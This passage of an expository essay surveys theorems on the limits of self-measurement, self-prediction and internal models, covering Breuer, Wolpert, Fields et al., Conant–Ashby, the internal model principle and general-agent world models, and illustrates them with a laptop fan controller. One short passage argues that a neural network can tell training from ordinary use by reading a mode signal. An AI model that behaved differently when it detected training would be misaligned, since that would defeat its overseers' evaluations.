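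The more serious problem is the move from what a theory can prove to what a computer can simulate. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025), a short preprint, illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. A laptop can still work out each generation from the one before, because applying the rules doesn't require knowing whether the pattern will settle. Redden concludes that a simulation of the universe would be impossible only if getting from one state of the universe to the next required solving an undecidable problem, and that nobody has found evidence that it does.

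Redden's objection seems correct. If the argument worked, it would also show that no computer can simulate a computer. Any consistent formal theory that covers everything Turing machines do is incomplete too, but a universal machine can simulate any Turing machine.

Faizal and colleagues would need a physical fact that somebody could measure but no program could compute. They say that Gödel's unprovable statements correspond to facts about black holes, but they don't construct such a statement. They also list undecidable questions in physics. For example, no algorithm can determine for every quantum system of a certain kind whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. Wolpert, commenting on other work about undecidable physical properties, says that experiments can't measure these properties, so they don't conflict with the assumption that a computer could work out whatever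 we can measure.

The published exchange about the paper deals with a different question. The paper drew on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths no machine can prove. In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) supports the paper's conclusion but asks for a clear statement that its non-algorithmic element belongs to nature and not to human minds. Khan had previously written papers with two of the four physicists.

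In *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything”*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agree with Khan and say that unprovable truths exist in nature just as solutions to Einstein's equations do. They argue that either a sound theory of everything includes non-algorithmic structures that exist in the physical world, or reality is inconsistent, and they reject the second option. They omit the possibility Redden describes, in which consistent, computable laws determine every event but no formal system can prove every truth about what those laws lead to.

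## A measuring device inside the system it measures

Wolpert's self-simulating computer has the laws of its universe built in, but a measuring device gets its facts by interacting with things. It records each result in its own physical state, for example in the bits of a display. If the device is part of the system it measures, that display is also part of what it has to report.

Suppose that a system consists of three bits, two in the device and one outside it. The device has four possible readings, but the whole system has eight possible states:

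| Device's reading | System's state if the outside bit is 0 | System's state if the outside bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110 | 111 |

Each reading fits two states of the system, so the reading alone can't determine which state the system is in. Extra memory doesn't help, because it becomes part of the system too. A third bit in the device would give it eight readings, but the system would then have 16 states. If anything outside the device can vary, a finite system always has at least twice as many states as the device has readings, so no part of the system can hold a full copy of the whole. A three-bit device outside the original system could record all eight of its states.

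This counting argument fails for a device with an endless tape, which has infinitely many readings. The numbering of pairs described earlier shows that these are enough to give every state of the whole its own number.

### Breuer's theorem

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved more generally that no observer, meaning any measuring device, can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem as saying that an observer can't distinguish two states of the whole system if its own state is the same in both, and that at least one such pair always exists. In the three-bit system, 010 and 011 are such a pair. The result still holds with an endless tape, because the environment can vary while the contents of the tape stay the same.

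The theorem assumes that something outside the device can vary without changing the device's state. It also assumes consistency, meaning that if a reading indicates some present state of the system, the device must show that reading in that state. A display of 00 can't correctly report that the system is now in state 110, because in that state the display shows 11.

To distinguish 010 from 011, the device would need a different reading for each. But the consistency condition requires both readings to be 01, so the device cannot distinguish them.

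The consistency condition applies only to reports about the present. A display of 00 can correctly mean that the system was in state 110 a moment ago.

The theorem also allows a device that has to distinguish only some of the system's states. Suppose the device starts at 00 and copies the outside bit into its own second bit. The system either stays in state 000 or goes from 001 to 011. Anyone who knows this procedure can infer from a display of 01 that the system is now in state 011. But the inference relies on already knowing how the device started and what has happened since. If the outside bit flips just after the copying, the system is in state 010 and the display still shows 01.

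Breuer's result covers classical and quantum systems, whether or not chance affects how they change. Chance makes no difference because the argument concerns the system's state at a single moment, however it arose. In quantum mechanics, the theorem implies that an observer can't measure certain correlations between itself and an outside system, called EPR correlations after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. Suppose the device and an outside object each contain one particle, and measuring either particle has two possible results. In one joint state the two particles always give the same result, and in another they always give opposite results. In both states, each particle on its own gives either result half the time. Distinguishing the two joint states therefore requires comparing results from both particles, because the device's particle alone doesn't reveal which state the pair is in.

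Physicists disagree about how much the theorem implies for quantum measurement. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse*, Breuer concluded that an observer inside a quantum system can't detect the collapse of the system's state into one definite outcome. His conclusion depends on a standard rule for deriving the state of a part from the state of the whole. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* objects that the rule gives only a statistical description, whereas an observer can examine a series of measurements one event at a time. If the observer's state differs depending on whether collapse has occurred, the theorem doesn't apply. The dispute is therefore about what counts as the observer's state, not about the logic of the proof.

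Relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation in which facts about a system hold only relative to other systems, makes the stronger claim that a system can't measure itself at all. Robson (2023), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality*, reports that Carlo Rovelli, who founded the interpretation, has derived this claim from impossibility theorems, but that others have challenged whether the theorems apply. Robson therefore adopts the claim as an axiom. Breuer's theorem would not prove it, because a system that can't distinguish all of its own states might still distinguish many of them.

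### Wolpert's inference devices

A device usually doesn't have to report the complete state of a system. It may only have to determine whether the sky will be cloudy at noon. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert developed a single theory of such tasks that covers observation, prediction, memory and control. He reviewed and extended it in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

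The theory starts with a set U of possible histories of the universe. Each history covers all of space and time, so it fixes the value of every physical variable, including the state of the device. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U. The setup function, X, specifies how the device is set up in each history, including the question put to it. The answer function, Y, gives the device's answer, which is "yes" in some histories and "no" in others.

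A universe with four histories is enough to show how this works. In each one, somebody asks the device a question in the morning, and the device answers at 11 o'clock:

| History | Setup (X) | Sky at noon | Answer (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Will it be cloudy?" | cloudy | yes |
| b | "Will it be cloudy?" | clear | no |
| c | "Will it be clear?" | cloudy | no |
| d | "Will it be clear?" | clear | yes |

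A device *weakly infers* a variable if, for each possible value of the variable, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers whether the variable has that value in every history with that setup. This device weakly infers the state of the sky, because its answer is correct in both histories where the question is about clouds and in both where it is about a clear sky.

The definition involves questions because Wolpert thinks that anyone who knows something should be able to answer questions about it. He criticises a common formal definition of knowledge on which a rock on the moon could "know" whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on the light. His 2007 paper describes a video of a falling tree, encrypted so that a scientist can't decode it. The video's contents depend on the fall, but the scientist doesn't observe the fall by watching the video.

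The definition is otherwise lenient enough to credit a device for an answer that is right by accident. Suppose some setup occurs only in histories with a clear sky. A device that always answers "no" under that setup counts as correctly answering "Will it be cloudy?", even if it has no information about the weather. A proof that a device fails by this standard is therefore stronger than a proof that it fails by a strict one.

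### A question that every device gets wrong

Every device fails to infer at least one variable, which is its own answer. To infer this variable, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer 'yes'?" and another that does the same for "Is your answer 'no'?" The correct answers in the four histories are:

| History | Device's answer (Y) | Correct answer to "Is your answer 'yes'?" | Correct answer to "Is your answer 'no'?" |
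|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| c | no | no | yes |
| d | yes | yes | no |

The device always answers "Is your answer 'yes'?" correctly, just as any prediction was correct for COMPLIANT. It answers "Is your answer 'no'?" incorrectly in every history, just as any prediction was wrong for CONTRARY. A new setup designed for this second question would add rows to the table, but the device's answer would be wrong in those rows too, so no setup can guarantee a correct answer, however many histories there are.

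The question doesn't have to mention the device. Wolpert applies the result to Laplace's demon. Let V′ be the set of noon states that develop from all the states of the universe at 11 o'clock in which the demon is thinking "yes". Suppose someone asks the demon that morning, "Will the universe be outside V′ at noon?" If it answers "yes" at 11, the universe will be in V′ at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", and different states never develop into the same one, the universe will be outside V′, so that answer is wrong too.

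Writing the correct answer into the demon's program beforehand doesn't help, because only the answer the demon finally gives counts. A second demon might answer the question correctly. But if the two work together as one device, they have a combined answer, and there is a new question that they get wrong.

Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was mistaken to think that an intellect (Laplace's "demon") with enough knowledge of the present could predict the whole future. The limit applies to a demon inside the universe that has to answer every yes-or-no question. But the proof gives no reason to think the demon would be wrong about the weather or the next eclipse. The demon could even truthfully announce, "I will answer 'no'", and then do so, because the announcement and the answer would be separate outputs and the proof concerns only the answer.

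### Where the self-reference comes in

Wolpert says that his results hold even though inference devices cannot refer to themselves, and that they require no limit on computing power. They would apply in a finite universe without chaos, and to a device that could solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light. He is clearly right about computing power, since the proof depends only on comparing two columns of answers, not on how the device produced them.

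Wolpert's remark about self-reference needs qualifying, because the choice of question brings self-reference in. "Is your answer 'no'?" asks about the device's own answer. Whoever constructs it reverses the device's answer function, which is the key step in the diagonal argument. The device itself can be as simple as a thermostat because, unlike a program built with Kleene's theorem, it doesn't need a copy of its own text or any model of itself. Wolpert describes his proofs as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars.

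Others use self-reference explicitly. Svozil derives limits on self-inspection from the general diagonal argument described earlier. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) considers an observer that tries to determine whether its own observations of some property are always correct. If it correctly finds that they are not, the finding seems to refute itself. Aerts concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

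One step in Aerts's proof is doubtful. He assumes that an observer that can test for a property can also test for its opposite, by swapping "yes" and "no". He then treats an observer testing for unreliability as if it were itself unreliable. But a reliable observer can look for unreliable ones and report that it has found none.

### Two devices that try to predict each other

A device that can't infer its own answer might get help from another device, but two devices can't always infer each other. Wolpert calls two devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one is possible with every setup of the other, and shows that at most one of them can weakly infer the other's answers.

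To see why, suppose that Alice and Bob are two such devices. Somebody asks Bob, "Is Alice's answer 'yes'?" and asks Alice, "Is Bob's answer 'no'?" If each could infer the other, each would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to its question. Because the setups are independent, some history contains both. If Bob answers "yes" in that history, he is right only if Alice also answers "yes", which makes her wrong. If he answers "no", he is right only if she also answers "no", which makes her wrong too.

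One of them can still infer the other. For example, Bob could wait until Alice has answered and then report what she said. In any group of devices with independent setups, at most one can infer all the others.

This result goes beyond the one about a single device, because neither Alice nor Bob has to answer a question directly about their own answer. The circularity arises only when the two questions are combined. If the setups aren't independent, there may be no history that contains both, and two devices can then sometimes infer each other.

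Wolpert also defines a stricter relation, *strong inference*. One device strongly infers a second if, for every setup of the second and every question about the second's answer, the first has a setup that forces the second into the given setup and guarantees a correct answer to the question. The first device can then reproduce the second's complete table of setups and answers, much as a universal machine reproduces the behaviour of other machines. Wolpert states that no universe can contain more than one device that is universal in this sense.

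Two such devices would have to strongly infer each other, and a short argument shows that they can't:

1. Choose any setup of device 1, and call it x1.
2. Device 2 must have a setup, x2, that forces device 1 into x1 and makes device 2's answer the opposite of device 1's.
3. Device 1 must have a setup that forces device 2 into x2 and makes the two answers the same. Since x2 forces device 1 into x1, this setup can only be x1.
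4. In any history with setup x1, the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

This limit does not apply to universal Turing machines. Each of a hundred laptops in a room can simulate any of the others. Simulating a machine means running a copy of its program without affecting the machine itself, whereas strong inference requires controlling the actual device and correctly answering a question about what it does.

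### Why self-simulation is still possible

Breuer's theorem is easy to reconcile with Wolpert's self-simulation lemma, although these results may seem to conflict with the lemma because the state that the computer works out includes its own. The theorem concerns the present state, and a report about an earlier moment doesn't have to satisfy the consistency condition. In the universe with one changing bit, for example, the computer's memory at time 5 was 0 1 4, which described the universe at time 3, when the memory held only 0.

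The counting argument doesn't rule out the computer's report either. The computer's instructions were fixed and its memory started blank, so the universe had only two possible states at time 3, one for each starting value of the environment's bit. The two possible final memories, 0 1 4 and 1 0 4, were enough to distinguish those states.

Wolpert's result about inference devices needs a different explanation, since he points out that it applies even when a device answers after the event in question. A device will answer "Is your answer 'no'?" incorrectly whether it takes a minute or a year. The self-simulating computer avoids this problem because it reports a state from before it finished its answer, so it doesn't have to describe that answer.

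In a deterministic universe, though, the earlier state determines the answer. Someone who read 0 1 4 and knew the computer's instructions could work out that it wrote 1 and 4 after time 3. This causes no contradiction, because the computer only has to write down the earlier state.

Suppose somebody changed the program so that the computer also had to say whether its final answer would be "no". The changed computer could still correctly report its state at an earlier time, and that state would determine its final answer. But its final "yes" or "no" would be wrong, for the same reason as before. The lemma guarantees that a program can compute the state of the universe at a fixed time. It doesn't cover this question, because the correct answer depends on what the computer replies.

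### Adding a part that monitors the rest

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue that adding a component to monitor the rest of a system does not get around these limits, since the system still cannot have a complete representation of itself. They call any description stored as data a "representation", whether or not the system uses it.

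In a model by Fields and colleagues, a finite system exchanges information with its environment only through a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. To interpret those bits, the system compares them with a physical standard, as someone measuring a table compares it with a ruler. They call the physical arrangement that does this a *quantum reference frame*. Except in trivially small cases, building one takes more bits than the frame reads.

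According to their theorem, a system can't use a reference frame to determine that frame's own size or its complete input-output function, which is the output it would give for every possible input. Nor can it use the frame to determine these facts about any other frame, inside or outside the system. The proof for a frame's own size is a counting argument, since a frame that reads eight bits can't record the state of the larger number of bits that make it up.

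The part about other components uses a different idea. Each component is hidden behind its own boundary, so the others can only send it inputs and observe its outputs. Fields and colleagues point out that, for classical systems, their result follows from Moore's theorem that no finite series of tests with limited precision can determine what function a closed box carries out. For example, if a box has lit a lamp on each of 1,000 button presses, it might always do so, or it might stop working at the 1,001st press.

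A monitoring component is like the person pressing the button. It receives only the signals that the rest of the system sends it, and it doesn't monitor itself. A second component that monitored the first would have the same two limitations. Fields and colleagues conclude that however many layers a system has, there will always be some inputs it can receive but can't predict from its model of itself or its surroundings. They also argue that an "executive" component can influence other components but can't reliably give them a function of its choice.

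The argument against completeness is convincing for facts a system has to learn by observing itself, but weaker for facts built into it. A program can contain its own text without observing anything, and a component with two input bits has only four possible inputs, so another component could contain a full table of its outputs. Fields and colleagues reply that, by Rice's theorem, even a system that has the program for a reference frame can't in general determine its input-output function. But the theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, and the systems they describe are finite.

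A system can use observation to find errors in its model of itself. One failed prediction can show that the model is wrong, although no finite series of tests can confirm a complete model. If a laptop's built-in model predicts a temperature of 60°C and the sensor reads 80°C, either the model or the sensor has an error.

Their description of self-knowledge as "fundamentally confabulatory" (made up after the event) goes further than the theorem. An account can leave things out without inventing anything, as a street map does. They cite Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people asked to explain their own behaviour often relied on shared theories about such behaviour and not on its actual causes. This is good evidence that people confabulate, but it comes from psychology and doesn't depend on the theorem.

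An artificial neural network can tell training from ordinary use if it receives a signal that has one value during training and another during use, provided that it can read the signal in both modes. They deny this in one of their examples, saying that a network can't represent which mode it is in and that such a signal would have no effect because it would be constant within each mode.

### Partial and coarse reports

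Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have useful models of themselves, as long as these are incomplete. A device can sometimes even give a correct report about the present state of the whole system, itself included. Suppose that the two-bit display in the three-bit system has to show, as a binary number, how many of the system's three bits are 0:

| Outside bit | Display | Whole system | Number of 0s |
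|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (two) | 100 | two |
| 1 | 01 (one) | 011 | one |

The display's own bits affect the number it has to show, but for each value of the outside bit, there is one number that is correct when displayed. That number is another fixed point. A designer who works out the two cases beforehand can build a device that reads the outside bit and shows the right number.

While the device works properly, anyone who knows its design can infer the system's complete state from the display, because only two of the eight states can occur. But if the display sticks at 10 when the outside bit changes to 1, the system is in state 101, which contains only one 0. The device's state has not changed, so nothing in it reveals the fault. A second observer could detect the fault by looking at both the display and the outside bit. Aerts makes a similar point about observers in general, and adds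 that the second observer would have the same problem with its own observations.

Most measuring devices report much less than the full state of the system they measure. A laptop's seven-bit temperature reading has at most 128 values, far fewer than the processor's possible states, but that is enough to show how close the chip is to its temperature limit.

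## A program that keeps its own processor cool

The laptop's fan program regulates the temperature of the chip it runs on, which it also helps to heat. Several theorems seem to prove that it can do this well only if it contains a model of the chip. But they use different definitions of "model", and none treats the machine that runs the regulator as a special case.

### Every good regulator

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby claimed that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". They also concluded that a living brain must form models of its environment, so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator.

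Their theorem concerns a system whose state S varies by chance, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z, which S and R together determine. For the fan program, S could be the workload, R the fan speed and Z the chip's temperature:

| Workload | Slow fan | Medium fan | Fast fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60°C | 50°C | 40°C |
| Medium | 70°C | 60°C | 50°C |
| Heavy | 80°C | 70°C | 60°C |

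Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

```
H(Z) = − sum over all outcomes z of p(z) × log2 p(z)
```

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. A program that runs the fan slowly under a light load, at medium speed under a medium load and fast under a heavy load always keeps the processor at 60°C, so the temperature's entropy is zero. Suppose the program instead chose between slow and medium with equal probability whenever the load was light. If the three loads were equally common, the temperature would be 60°C five times in six and 50°C otherwise, giving an entropy of about 0.65 bits.

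According to the theorem, the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state with the same action. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy sometimes answers a state s with action r1 and sometimes with r2, and that these lead to different outcomes.
2. One of the two outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. Choosing the action that leads to it more often makes the two probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so all the actions that the regulator takes in state s must lead to the same outcome.
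3. Choosing at random between actions with the same outcome achieves nothing. The simplest regulator therefore always takes one of them, and its actions are given by a mapping h from states to actions.

In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping. The fan program is a model of the workload because light, medium and heavy loads correspond to slow, medium and fast fan speeds. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that regulators that aren't models can be equally successful, but call them unnecessarily complex. So even in this sense of "model", they don't prove their title's claim that every good regulator must be a model.

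### A weak sense of "model"

Suppose a more powerful fan, at full speed, held the chip at 40°C under any workload. A program that always chose full speed would have zero entropy and no needless randomness. It would also have a mapping from workloads to actions, with every workload mapped to "full speed". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* makes the general objection that the best regulator may do the same thing whatever the state, and that it isn't sensible to call such a regulator a model. The article also repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which has very low entropy but is useless to anyone in the room.

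In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) calls the title and summary of the 1970 paper perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. Modeling a system usually means reconstructing its variables or structure from some information about them. But the proof assumes that the regulator already has perfect information about the system's state, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator whose action simply copied that state would count as a model.

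The proof can be extended to a regulator that has only indirect evidence, such as sensor readings. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* shows that if two readings imply the same probabilities for the system's state, a good regulator responds to both in the same way. It therefore behaves like one that first works out those probabilities and then acts on them alone. But the result concerns only inputs and outputs. A table that listed a fan speed for each reading would satisfy it without containing any probabilities. (Whether even a useful mapping of this kind deserves the name "representation" is the question raised by the steam governor, in the next case.)

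Defining success by entropy is less of a problem than the thermostat example suggests. According to a reply in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, one can choose an outcome variable whose entropy falls as the result improves, but the original proof doesn't work for that variable.

### Memory and a later choice

Wentworth's repair makes stored information useful to the regulator. The regulator receives data X, keeps a summary M of it, and then loses access to X. Later it receives more data Y, which determines what problem it faces, and it must act using only M and Y.

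Suppose a chip has four cores and exactly one has a faulty cooler. At startup, the fan program uses a thousand temperature readings to identify the faulty core, then must delete them. Later, a request names two free cores, and the program has to give a hot job to one that isn't faulty. If the request always named cores 1 and 2, one stored bit would be enough, meaning "use core 1" or "use core 2". If it could name any pair, the stored value M would have to differ for each possible faulty core. For example, if M were the same whether core 2 or core 3 was faulty, the program would choose wrongly in one of those cases when the request named cores 2 and 3. M therefore needs four possible values, which fit in two bits.

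In general, the readings may leave some doubt about the system's state, and the relevant information is then the probability of each state given X. Wentworth proves that M must correspond exactly to these probabilities under four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator has to keep some of it.
- M contains as little information as the task allows.
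- For any two different sets of probabilities, some later request Y has a different best response.

This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "model". The stored bits carry information about the chip, and the program uses them to decide what to do. The theorem does not determine the encoding, so the program could store the faulty core's number as any of the four two-bit strings.

The theorem depends heavily on the third condition, because a program with plenty of memory could keep all thousand readings and look for the faulty core only when a request arrived. It would make the same decisions, but M would contain only the raw readings. The repaired theorem also does not apply to the ordinary fan program, which has the same task every time and may need no memory at all.

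### The internal model principle

A reader of *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything, and that the theorem doesn't cover it. The 1970 setup doesn't include time, and its regulator never measures the outcome. Most control systems, including the fan program, repeatedly measure the outcome and correct it, which is called *feedback*.

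Control theory has its own result about models in such systems. Let x be the number of degrees by which the chip is above its target temperature, and let x' be the rate at which x changes. Suppose that:

```
x' = −x + u + d
```

The term −x is the chip's natural loss of heat, u is the effect of the fan (negative when it cools), and d is a disturbance, here a constant heating of 1. A simple program uses *proportional control*, which sets the cooling in proportion to the deviation, for example u = −9x. The temperature settles where x' is zero:

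```
0 = −x − 9x + 1,  so  x = 0.1
```

The chip stays a tenth of a degree too warm. This error can't disappear, because the program cools only when there is an error, and without cooling the chip would warm up again. Changing the 9 to 99 reduces the error to 0.01 degrees, but no number removes it completely.

An *integrator* does. This is a running total, w, that grows while the chip is too warm and shrinks while it is too cold. The program subtracts it from the control:

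```
w' = 16x
u = −9x − w
```

Now the system can settle only where w has stopped changing, so x must be 0. The fan must then supply exactly 1 unit of cooling, so w must be 1. Starting from the target temperature with an empty total, the two programs do the following:

| Time | Deviation, proportional control | Deviation, with integrator | Running total w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.058 | 0.52 |
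| 1 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

A constant disturbance obeys the equation d' = 0. When the error is zero, the integrator obeys the same equation, w' = 0, and in this sense it is an *internal model* of the disturbance. It can therefore keep producing any constant value with no input. The program needs this ability because it has to keep cooling the processor even when the error is zero.

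The program needs other models to handle other disturbances. If the heating grows steadily, with d equal to the time t, one integrator leaves an error of 1/16, and the program needs a second integrator to remove it. If the heating rises and falls in a regular wave, the program needs a part that can oscillate at the same frequency.

Wonham and Francis (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved the general result for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. If a regulator keeps the error at zero in the long run, and still does so after small changes in certain properties of the system, then it uses feedback from the quantity it regulates and contains a copy of the equations that generate the disturbance and the target. Wonham (2018) states, for a much wider class of systems, that perfect regulation with feedback requires an internal model,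 and that perfect regulation that survives small changes requires both.

The condition about small changes excludes programs that have the heating built in as a fixed number. A programmer who knew that the heating was 1 could write u = −9x − 1, which also makes the error zero. But if the heating rose to 2, this program would leave an error of 0.1, whereas the integrator, which infers the heating from past errors, would climb to 2 and remove the error.

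The running total w is better described as the steady command that brings the sensor's reading to the target than as a representation of the heating, although w and the heating both equal 1 here. If the fan had only half its expected effect, w would settle at 2 while the heating was still 1. If the sensor read half a degree too low, w would settle at 0.5 and the chip would stay half a degree too warm. The principle guarantees a copy of the disturbance's equation, d' = 0, but not a measurement of the disturbance's size. It also doesn't require a model of the chip. The program contains no equation for how the chip loses heat, and would still remove the error if the chip lost heat twice as fast.

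Conant and Ashby thought regulation by error inferior, because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat if the blood cools, but nerves in the skin normally detect cold air and trigger a response before that happens. The integrator does respond late, and the chip gets almost 0.08 degrees too warm before it recovers. A program that could read the list of waiting jobs might speed up the fan in advance, but it would need some information about how much heat each job produces.

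### Agents that can pursue many goals

The fan program has one goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can pursue enough different goals must contain much more information about its environment. In the paper, a *world model* is a set of estimates of the probability that each action, in each state of the environment, leads to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues also object that a constant action can count as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense.

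They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. It must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random. It accepts goals made up of steps, such as "reach state A, then state B", and of alternatives, such as "do this or that". The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Finally, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition, then anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its actions can estimate P with an error of at most:

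```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that running a job at full speed triggers an emergency slowdown of the chip with probability 0.2. Someone asks a program to run ten such jobs and to achieve one of two results, either at most r slowdowns or more than r. Each option requires a different first action, so the program's choice is visible at once:

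| r | Chance of at most r slowdowns | Chance of more than r | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | more than r |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than r |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | at most r |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | at most r |

A program that always chooses the better option switches at r = 2, and two slowdowns in ten runs suggest a probability of 0.2. An imperfect program may switch a little too early or too late, so the bound includes δ. With P = 0.2, δ = 0.2 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.063. Making the goals a hundred times as deep reduces this bound to about 0.006.

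The bound is much less informative about rare events. If the probability of a slowdown were 0.001, the permitted error at depth 101 would be 0.005, so the program need not distinguish a slowdown that happens once in a thousand runs from one that never happens. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. Such an agent can rely on knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely.

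They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to achieve deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. Agents may choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The method needs this limit because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always have at least half the best possible chance, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Suppose a program prefers "no slowdown in the next 7 runs" to "a slowdown on the next run",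 but reverses that preference when the 7 becomes an 8. If its choices are the best possible, these two preferences alone place the probability between 0.188 and 0.204.

The other extension covers agents that can't fully observe their environment, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals concern the environment's real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. Because there is no time limit, such an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first action, but that first action still depends on the probabilities. Cifuentes notes that if goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying environment.

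These theorems show that the information is in the agent's *policy*, the complete rule that gives its action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues note that the theorems don't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. Someone can extract the probabilities by questioning the agent about thousands of goals, much as the forester counts tree rings, but this doesn't show that anything inside the agent reads them. Their statement that the agent must have *learned* the model goes slightly beyond the proof, since a programmer could have built the policy in.

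If a program controls its own chip, the theorem's environment could be that chip, and the world model would then describe the host. But the theorem's assumptions fit this case badly. It assumes that the policy always returns an action, but a real program stops if its chip overheats and shuts down. It also assumes that the environment can return to earlier states, which a burnt-out chip can't do.

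### Beliefs supplied by an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every successful regulator in their framework, including the simplest fan program. This generality requires a notion of a model that depends partly on the observer.

They treat the regulator and its environment as two deterministic machines that change in discrete steps. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combined states that count as success. The regulator is good if the good set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of combined states that the two machines never leave once they are in it.

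Suppose that a fan program has two states, "off" and "on". The chip gets 10°C warmer at each step with the fan off and 10°C cooler with it on. The sensor reports only "hot" at 70°C or above, "cold" at 50°C or below, and "medium" in between. The program switches the fan on when the report is "hot", switches it off when the report is "cold", and otherwise leaves it alone. If the good set is every state in which the chip is between 50°C and 70°C, four combined states repeat forever:

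| Step | Fan | Temperature | Next sensor report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | 50°C | medium |
| 1 | off | 60°C | hot |
| 2 | on | 70°C | medium |
| 3 | on | 60°C | cold |

These four states are a regulating set. An observer can interpret each state of the program as a belief about the chip's temperature. "Off" occurs in the set only with 50°C or 60°C, so the observer reads it as the belief that the chip is at one of these temperatures. Likewise, the observer reads "on" as the belief that the chip is at 60°C or 70°C.

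The program's beliefs also change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believed the chip was at 50°C or 60°C and left the fan off would expect 60°C or 70°C next. On hearing "hot", they would conclude it was at 70°C. The program moves to "on", which means "60°C or 70°C". This is less precise but still true, and the definition allows a regulator to discard information as long as it doesn't rule out anything the evidence leaves possible.

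Virgo and colleagues prove that a machine is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently with its environment and always imply that its goal is being met. The proof is short because the belief attached to each state of the regulator is the list of environment states that occur with that state in the regulating set. The regulator and its environment stay inside this set if and only if the beliefs change consistently.

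The model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its single "belief" never changes, however complicated the door's movements. Virgo and colleagues accept that their theorem gives the doorstop a model, but advise against taking it seriously. Their example at the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The fan program, with two beliefs that overlap at 60°C, is much closer to the doorstop.

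The theorem therefore does not show that the program has to contain anything beyond what makes it work. The beliefs cannot be identified from the program alone, because the observer has to choose what counts as the regulator, what its goal is, and which regulating set to use. The program's behaviour limits these choices but does not fully determine them.

The first choice determines whether the model is about the host. The beliefs are about the chip if the observer treats the program as the regulator and the chip as its environment. If the observer instead treats the whole laptop as the regulator, the chip's temperature is part of the laptop's own state, and the beliefs are about the room. Virgo and colleagues point out that, on their account, a living system that regulates itself likewise has a model of its environment.

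### The same program on another machine

Suppose an engineer moves the fan program to a second computer, which reads the first chip's sensor and controls its fan through a cable. The program still runs the fan fast for heavy workloads, its integrator still cancels a constant disturbance, and an observer can still interpret its two states as beliefs about the first chip. The theorems require the program to contain information about the thing it controls or the disturbance it cancels, but none requires information about the second computer, which is now its host. The required information is about the host only when the program runs on the chip it cools.

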